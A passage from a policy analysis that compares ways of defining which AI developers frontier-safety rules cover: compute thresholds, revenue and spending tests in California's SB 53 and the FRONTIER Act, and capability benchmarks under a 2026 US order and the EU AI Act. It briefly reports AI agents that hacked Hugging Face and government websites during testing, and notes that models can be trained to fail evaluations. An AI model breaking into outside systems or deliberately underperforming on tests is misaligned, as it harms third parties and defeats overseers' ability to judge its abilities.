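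Maldonado and Sexton both relied on this projection in 2026, but its median may be too high for 2027. The projection leaves out improvements in training methods, because Epoch AI saw little evidence of how they would affect investment. If developers can get better models without larger runs, fewer runs will cross the line. The largest run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely above Grok 3's, though developers may well have done larger runs in secret.

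Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest evidence so far that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP were less common than people assumed. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish as saying that some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's compute figure covers post-training as well as pre-training. Uncounted reinforcement learning therefore can't explain why the figure is so low.

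In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, because one such model is enough. But many of its other models are not frontier models, so duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover them. The threshold may identify the biggest American labs tolerably well but fail to identify dangerous models. It covers neither a company like DeepSeek, whose training runs stay far below it, nor that company's models.

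### How efficiency moves the line

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by g every year. An ability that takes C₀ today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. If g is 3, two years divide the requirement by nine, and an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25. The threshold in the law has not moved, but in terms of what it lets through it has risen ninefold.

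The result depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI cited existing estimates of g from 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

| Yearly gain (g) | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute after three years for what once took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3 | 1.4 years | 6.7 × 10^23 |

A little over three years passed between Biden's order and Anthropic's disclosure. By then, even at the slowest rate, a developer could have used about a sixth of the compute to build the kind of model the order was written for. At the middle rate, such a model would also fall below the EU's threshold.

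A single yearly rate is a simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. His hypothetical example is a method that saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A rate measured on small experiments would then understate the leaders' gains, and a rate measured at the frontier would overstate a university laboratory's gains.

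At any one time, developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's pre-training used more data than any other model's, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements that its competitors had already made. A compute threshold can impose more legal duties on the less efficient of two companies, even when their models are equally capable.

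The rate may also rise. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects AI systems that do algorithmic research to speed up that progress even if training runs don't grow much. If so, a threshold that legislators review once a year could be several-fold out of date at each review.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Compute used after training can also improve a model's abilities. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and often does better the longer it works. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so for the model with 500 billion active parameters, a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^15 FLOP, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^17. The longer answer may solve a problem that the direct answer gets wrong, but the law treats the model the same in both cases because its training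 compute hasn't changed.

Compute used to run a model after training weakens the link between a training compute threshold and the risk. Someone who wants to find a flaw in a bank's software can let a smaller model work for longer, or run a thousand copies of it. Maldonado similarly objects that much of the cost of a reasoning model comes from answering queries, so models with the same capabilities can fall under different rules. Epoch AI avoids using test scores to estimate the training compute of such models because the scores partly reflect the compute spent on the answers.

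Adding inference compute to the total would be difficult. A popular model that answers simple questions for a billion people uses an enormous amount of it without becoming any more dangerous. A 500-billion-parameter model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use that much again after generating about 100 trillion tokens of answers. Risk depends more on how much compute a user can use on one hard task, and a developer doesn't know that when it starts training.

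Generating training data raises a different problem. Suppose a company has a large model with 500 billion active parameters write 10 trillion tokens of worked examples, and then trains a smaller model, with 50 billion active parameters, on all of them. The two steps take

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP to write the examples, and

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on them.

Whether the smaller model took 3 × 10^24 or 1.3 × 10^25 operations to train depends on whether generating its synthetic data counts. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation, which would put this model above the European threshold. California's definition mentions the training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the production of data. A developer could reasonably read it as excluding more than three quarters of this model's compute.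 If the larger model belongs to another company, the smaller model's developer may not know how much compute went into the answers it bought.

Even for reinforcement learning, which California does count, it is partly unclear which computing to include. The model first generates many attempts at a task, and then the developer adjusts the weights. The natural reading of "computing for … reinforcement learning" includes both steps, but a developer close to the threshold has an incentive to count only the adjustments.

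The largest omission is probably research compute. Developers test many training methods on smaller runs before a big one, and none of that compute counts towards the final model's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. At the same speed and utilisation as before, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 41 hours. OpenAI needs much of this capacity to serve its users, but the comparison shows that the threshold covers only a small part of a leading lab's resources. A company that uses a lot of compute on experiments and then does one efficient training run can end up with a better model and a lower count.

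### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They claim that regulators can use compute to decide where to look first, and should then use other tests to judge what they find. Sexton calls training compute a "workable proxy" but argues that definitions should become dynamic and focus on capability. California's legislators similarly conceded in SB 53 (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

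Calling the compute threshold a first filter is a good defence of the EU's law but a weaker one of the American state laws, because a first filter needs a second stage. In Europe, a developer above the threshold can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can bring in a developer below it. The American state laws include no further assessment of a model's abilities, so the first filter's result is final, whatever the drafters intended.

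A compute threshold used as a first filter should be low, because later tests can release harmless models that it catches but won't be applied to dangerous models that it misses. Anthropic supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. That is a plausible reason to take the proposal seriously, although Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, and a lower threshold would also cover smaller rivals.

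Lowering the threshold would probably add fewer models than one might fear. Sexton cites projections of 239 models above 10^26 in 2030 and 357 above 10^25, so a tenfold cut would increase the number by about half. The true increase would be larger, since Epoch's data misses more of the models far from the frontier. The bigger problem is that even a threshold of 10^25 would miss DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

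McCandlish also blames reliance on the threshold for a gap in California's rules, which did not cover the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the gap a mistake. The threshold may be only part of the reason. SB 53 defines the incidents that developers must report mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic harm, so a break-in at a software company might not qualify however much compute was used to train the model. In November the state proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Such standards would depend much less on where the compute threshold is set.

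Some developers have begun to look for an alternative to training compute. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the trend in the company's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own figures. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in methods, so developers can't pass the limit unnoticed by training more efficiently. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever that stage adds. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks that a complete regime for pacing would have to offset.

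The erosion of compute thresholds is more serious for a slowdown than for audits, because whoever enforces a slowdown has to find every developer that could catch up. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, a secret project needs fewer chips. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a model of that level would still need 10^26 FLOP.

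A cluster at the draft treaty's hardware limit of sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations, so nobody could secretly train a model with that much compute on one today. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year for four years, training an equally capable model would take 1/81 of the compute, and the cluster could do it in about six years. A treaty of this kind would therefore have to restrict research into training methods too, or keep lowering its hardware limit. Davidson's point about scale makes this somewhat less worrying, since improvements that mainly help enormous training runs would help a hidden cluster of sixteen chips much less.

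## Drawing the line by company size and spending

A rule can also classify developers by the size of the company rather than by the models it makes. Bank regulators often give a bank extra duties because of its size, whatever loans it makes. For AI developers, the usual measures of size are revenue and spending on AI. California already combines revenue with its compute threshold, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would add spending.

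### The argument for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI regulation should be entity-based, covering large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. A company knows its budget in advance, so this test gives the same early notice as a compute threshold.

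One reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give for drawing the line by company is that models change too fast. In September 2024, shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They expect the group of companies at the frontier, and those companies' budgets, to change more slowly, and think legislators without technical training will find companies easier to follow than models.

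Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main reason is that much of the risk doesn't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models may also be dangerous only in combination. They imagine a company with a highly capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

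Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a rule that applies to each new model needs a definition of "new". Under an entity-based rule, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in any of its systems.

A developer could evade a spending test by splitting itself up. For example, one that spends $1.8 billion a year could become two companies that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long experience with such splits. Bankruptcy courts can treat related companies as one, labour law has a test for whether separate firms are really a single enterprise, and banking rules have tests for common control. They also think a suspicious split would be easy to spot, since only five to ten American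 firms build frontier systems. Their argument is persuasive for a famous American lab, but less so for a foreign company whose accounts no American regulator can inspect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find under-inclusion a more worrying objection. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a test based on spending would miss many of the developers that mattered. They say they have no very good answer to this, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems will pose risks that others don't. This is a reasonable defence of entity-based regulation as one layer of a regime, but it doesn't help much with a slowdown, which can fail if one developer catches up cheaply.

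### How California's revenue line rose

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. The bill's author then agreed to add a revenue test of $100 million a year to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, according to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal earlier that month.

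By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also gave some duties to developers below the threshold, which had none in the July version. Every developer with a model above 10^26 operations was now a "frontier developer" with some duties, and revenue decided only whether it was a "large frontier developer" with more of them.

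A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller ones must report serious incidents and, with each new frontier model, publish a short report on details such as its intended uses and the languages it supports.

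Using revenue from the preceding calendar year delays when a company counts as large. A company that launched its first product in January 2026 and earned $2 billion from it that year would not qualify until January 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies both a revenue test and a spending test. Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and four other members. It is a stand-alone version of part of the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

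All three of its tiers require the developer to have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The amounts are totals for the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. The duties in the table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Trahan's office. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

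| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; have a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
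| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment of its safeguards |

A billion dollars over three years averages $333 million a year, a third of what the Carnegie paper's sample text requires. The three-year window also covers companies that are growing quickly. One that spends $150 million, then $300 million, then $600 million reaches $1.05 billion in its third year, while still well short of $1 billion in any single year. Companies can also stay covered after they stop spending. If a developer spends $1.5 billion in one year and then stops, the full amount counts toward its total for another two years.

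The bill has had no recorded action since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026), but efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

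### A start-up with $1.5 billion of spending and no revenue

Suppose a start-up has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years, $1.1 billion of it in the last year. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but has no revenue, so it is not a large developer in California. It isn't one under the FRONTIER Act either, because a developer must meet both tests and it meets only the spending test. The Carnegie paper's sample text would cover it.

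The table compares it with three other invented developers, all with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The entries are based on the assumptions that a parent company counts as an affiliate and that none of the developers plans a sharp increase in spending.

| Developer | California | FRONTIER Act | Carnegie sample text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up, with no revenue | Not large | Not large | Covered |
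| The same start-up after its first $60 million of sales | Not large | Large | Covered |
| A company with $600 million of revenue last year and $800 million of AI spending in three years | Large | Not large | Not covered |
| A laboratory that has spent $200 million, owned by a retailer with $50 billion of yearly sales and $300 million of other AI spending | Large | Not large | Not covered |

Some real companies resemble the start-up. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Discovery Loop and Mirendil have each raised $1.2 billion. Their AI spending may still be below $1 billion, and they may not have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but any of them could afford to train one. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million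 at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

The start-up would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to report serious incidents. But both texts require a report on a new model only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a company that keeps its model to itself does not have to publish one. The duty to report risks from internal use would be the most relevant to such a company, but both texts impose it only on large developers.

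The events of 2026 suggest that a company with no customers can still do a lot of harm. Lau and colleagues describe AI agents that broke into outside systems, including government websites, while their developers were still testing them. A company might also use its best model only to build better ones, which is what worries many supporters of a slowdown most.

The $50 million revenue test in the FRONTIER Act is therefore hard to justify. It makes a difference only for developers that have already spent $1 billion, so it can't be meant to protect poor companies. It exempts only well-funded companies that sell little or nothing. An earlier version, the draft Great American AI Act, required more than $50 million in revenue even for the lowest tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that draft, the start-up would not have been a frontier developer at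 all.

Both texts also keep the weaknesses of the compute threshold. A developer must meet every test for a tier, so the money tests can only remove developers, not add ones that the compute threshold missed. A company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion of AI spending would be outside all three federal tiers if it trained each of its models with slightly less than 10^26 operations. This case is plausible, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were below that level. The Carnegie proposal avoids the problem because spending alone is enough to qualify a developer.

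### What counts as AI spending

The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI. This solves several problems with counting training compute. Spending on failed runs, small experiments, synthetic data and researchers' salaries all plausibly counts as development, so a company can't avoid coverage by spending heavily on research and then doing one efficient training run.

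The cost of answering customers' questions is not on the list, which seems right, but developers use the same chips for that and for research. If a company buys $2 billion of chips and uses them for research and training 40% of the time, its development spending could be $800 million, which is too little to make it a large developer. At 50% it would be $1 billion, which is enough. The bill's definition has no method for dividing shared costs, so companies near the line would have some room to choose one that suits them.

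The definition applies whether a company records a cost as an immediate expense or as an asset whose cost it spreads over several years. Otherwise, a company could buy a data centre and report only a fraction of the price each year. The definition is less clear about deals in which no cash changes hands, such as when a compute provider lets a start-up use its chips in return for shares. The start-up has arguably "incurred" a cost, but it would need to put a price on it.

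The definition is also very broad, because it counts spending on any kind of AI, including a car manufacturer's self-driving software and a social network's system for choosing advertisements. The compute threshold makes this matter less, since a car manufacturer that has never trained a frontier model isn't covered however much it spends. A rule that used spending alone would need a narrower definition, such as the one in the Carnegie paper's sample text, which counts only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

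Revenue is much easier to check than spending on "AI-related development", because companies already calculate revenue for their tax returns and investors, while AI-related development is not a standard line in company accounts. But revenue mostly measures how well a company sells.

### Whose money counts

California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates' money toward a company's size, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a company. This also brings in small laboratories with rich owners, like the one owned by the retailer in the table. Aramco, the Saudi oil company that Epoch AI listed among developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, is a realistic example. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and California's law applied to it, its oil sales would immediately make it a large frontier developer.

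The working group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto warned that size tests would cover "massive, established companies in other industries" that were only exploring AI, according to the September committee analysis. California's compute threshold prevents most such cases, because a company that is only exploring AI doesn't train a model with 10^26 operations.

Whether the remaining cases are mistakes depends on what the size test is for. If it is meant to spare companies that can't afford the paperwork, counting the retailer's sales makes sense, because the retailer can pay for its laboratory's compliance. If size is meant to indicate danger, the retailer's sales are irrelevant. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than California's law, because it also requires the group as a whole to have spent $1 billion on AI.

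Read literally, the federal bill's definition of an affiliate leaves out direct control. It covers an entity that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another "through an intermediary". A parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company would therefore count, but one that owns it directly would not. California's law uses the more common wording, which includes both direct and indirect control. A court might treat the federal omission as a drafting error, but a developer near a threshold would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

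The bill also doesn't define "control", which matters most for joint ventures and investors. Suppose two companies with $100 billion of revenue each own half of a new laboratory. If control means a majority of the votes, neither company controls the laboratory and none of their revenue counts, but if it means strong influence over decisions, both control it and their revenue counts.

Minority stakes raise the same difficulty more often. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have done so in Anthropic, without taking majorities. Those labs are so big that it doesn't matter whether the stakes count as control, but it could matter a great deal for a start-up. If a technology giant's 30% stake counted as control, a start-up with no revenue could count as large in California from the day it started training a frontier model, and as very large under the FRONTIER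 Act. If the stake didn't count, the giant could fund most of the start-up's work while the start-up stayed in the lowest tier.

A fixed ownership percentage would settle many of these cases. US banking law treats 25% of a bank's voting shares as control, and export controls have also used ownership percentages. But investors can avoid the threshold by holding 24.9%, so banking law also has a test for controlling influence.

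Applying a revenue threshold that counts affiliates also requires knowing who owns each company. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to keep up-to-date ownership filings with the state. But a developer that leaves out an affiliate's revenue may conclude that it isn't large and so doesn't have to file. Asking every frontier developer for its ownership details would avoid this problem with little added burden.

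### Sparing small firms

Supporters of size tests want to protect competition and save regulators' time. A framework, an audit and a legal team take up a far larger share of a ten-person start-up's budget than of Google's, so rules that apply to everyone can help the biggest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that governments have few people who understand frontier AI and should not spread them thinly. Anthropic made a similar case to California's legislators, writing that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

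Critics reply that size is a poor guide to danger. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. The working group called company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" for the same reason and cited DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used that passage to argue that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Their argument may be right even though they represent many large companies, which would gain if their smaller competitors had the same duties.

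The stronger examples against California's $500 million revenue test are developers that cross the 10^26 compute threshold but earn little. They include start-ups that haven't begun to sell and developers that give their weights away, whose models can spread widely and permanently without bringing in much money. DeepSeek is a weaker example because its models are far below the compute threshold, so removing the revenue test would not have brought them under the law.

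How much these omissions matter depends on the duty. Small companies already have to report incidents in California, and exempting them from writing a long framework document probably does little harm if their models are weak. Exempting them from audits is riskier, because an auditor would want to see a dangerous model whoever made it. Exempting them from a slowdown could defeat its purpose, since a well-funded start-up with no products has no customers to lose and could overtake the companies that had agreed to wait.

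Spending is the better of the two measures for these stricter duties because it gives some indication of what a company is trying to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could also cover any developer that either trained a model above the compute threshold or spent enough on AI. That would include both the start-up with $1.5 billion of spending and the large company with efficient models. It would also cover some companies that spend a lot but build nothing dangerous, and it would still miss a developer that reached the same abilities cheaply.

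## Drawing the line by what the model can do

Training compute and spending are useful mainly as clues to what a developer's models can do. A regime could instead test the models directly. An absolute test would cover any model that can do some specific dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network, while a relative test would cover any model that comes close enough in ability to the best one available.

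### The American test of hacking ability

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for an absolute test. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a model.) The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

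A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which get it early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Both steps are voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold provides a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order did. That seems right, because a model that can break into a bank's systems reaches the threshold whether its developer used 10^26 operations to train it or a twentieth of that, and whether the developer is Google or a start-up without revenue.

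Who decides is more contentious. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. An extra check would take time, but it is more necessary for a classified test than for a public one, because other researchers can't try to reproduce the classified results.

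### What the August framework covers

On 4 August, White House staff showed a group of companies the voluntary framework that the order had called for. The White House did not publish it, so outsiders know about it through people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

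Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, notes that developers and the White House may interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Its sources expected the framework to cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' sources thought it would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

The term "state-of-the-art" makes the test depend partly on how a model compares with others. Suppose a model crosses the NSA's threshold in August, and by the following spring ten better models are on the market. The older model can still do everything that worried the NSA, but it's no longer state of the art. If its developer then makes a new version with the same hacking abilities, the framework might not cover it. That would make sense if the government only wanted early warning of new abilities, since it would already know about these, but not if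 it wanted to check every dangerous model before release.

It is also unclear which companies are taking part. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the White House, and that only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing on the framework. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

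Participation is described as voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can't safely refuse. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration approved in July. The Center is a persistent critic of the Trump administration, but Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who also calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If they are right, a company that crosses the secret threshold could lose control over when it launches its products.

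### Open models and the secret threshold

The August framework excluded models with open weights and specified that nothing in it restricted such models after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering expanding the framework to include them. Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

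It is not publicly known whether the White House made that change. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers among the open questions. Open-source developers had the most at stake but little chance to find out, because the White House largely left them out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

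If the test is dangerous ability, leaving out open models is hard to justify. Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, set off the process that led to the order. If open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months on cyber, as Barry estimates, anyone could download a model with similar abilities around October or November. Review before release also matters more for an open model, because the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or add safeguards later.

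The exclusion makes some sense for Chinese models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. A second, unnamed source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. The NSA can still download these models and run its benchmark on them without anyone's permission, but only after their release, and a high score wouldn't oblige Moonshot to do anything.

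Excluding American open models may not help their developers much either. Some people Nolan spoke to thought these developers would benefit from fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

Some secrecy is reasonable in a test like this. A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them, or train it to fail them. A detailed cyber benchmark could also suggest methods of attack.

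But a regime can keep its test questions secret and still publish its rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified, and that administration officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate". Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said that nobody really understood what would put a model "in the penalty box".

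A large lab can ask the NSA whether it is covered, but a new company may not know to ask, and its investors can't estimate the risk of a delayed launch. The government could avoid most of these problems by publishing which abilities count and roughly how much of each is too much. For example, it could cover any model that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and exploit it without human help, while keeping secret which software it uses for the test. By September, the secrecy had also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

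### The European comparison with the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act uses capability as its basic test and treats training compute as evidence of it. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

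A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute used. If a training run had gone badly, for instance, test scores far below those of the leading models would be obvious evidence. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must meet the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

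The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers benchmark results, how autonomously the model can work and how well it learns new tasks, along with the model's size, training data and number of users. The law presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A widely used model could therefore qualify with somewhat weaker test results.

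Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the law could treat them as posing systemic risk only through designation. Designation requires officials to notice a model, gather evidence and reach a decision that can survive a legal challenge, and models change quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and had replaced it with a much stronger model by early November. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so designation and rebuttal have had little time to build a track record.

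The European definition also doesn't say how close a model must come to the most advanced ones. A strict reading of "match or exceed" the most advanced models would have covered only Claude Fable 5.2 and perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. A loose reading would also have covered models from Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the best Chinese developers. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models in almost the same words and describes the result as "a moving relative benchmark". Neither definition sets a margin, so someone has to decide case by case.

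### What a score depends on

Any rule based on ability, absolute or relative, needs a reliable score, and a model doesn't have a single score that everyone will agree on. One reason is that results depend on how often it may try. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − 0.95^n.

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 64% in twenty attempts and over 99% in a hundred. Under a legal threshold of 50%, the model is exempt if the evaluator allows one attempt but covered if the evaluator allows twenty. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks necessary knowledge will fail every time, but the number of attempts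 still matters a great deal. So do the tools the model may use and how long it may work. A rule has to specify all three, or two honest evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Safeguards also make scores harder to interpret, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model can't do the task or that it refused to try. The distinction matters little for a model with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Thieves could do the same with a closed model if they copied its weights. An evaluator should therefore test a version without safeguards, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

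The choice of tests also determines which dangers count. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. A broad index, by contrast, averages many abilities, most of them harmless, so a model that is excellent at one dangerous task and mediocre at everything else may rank low.

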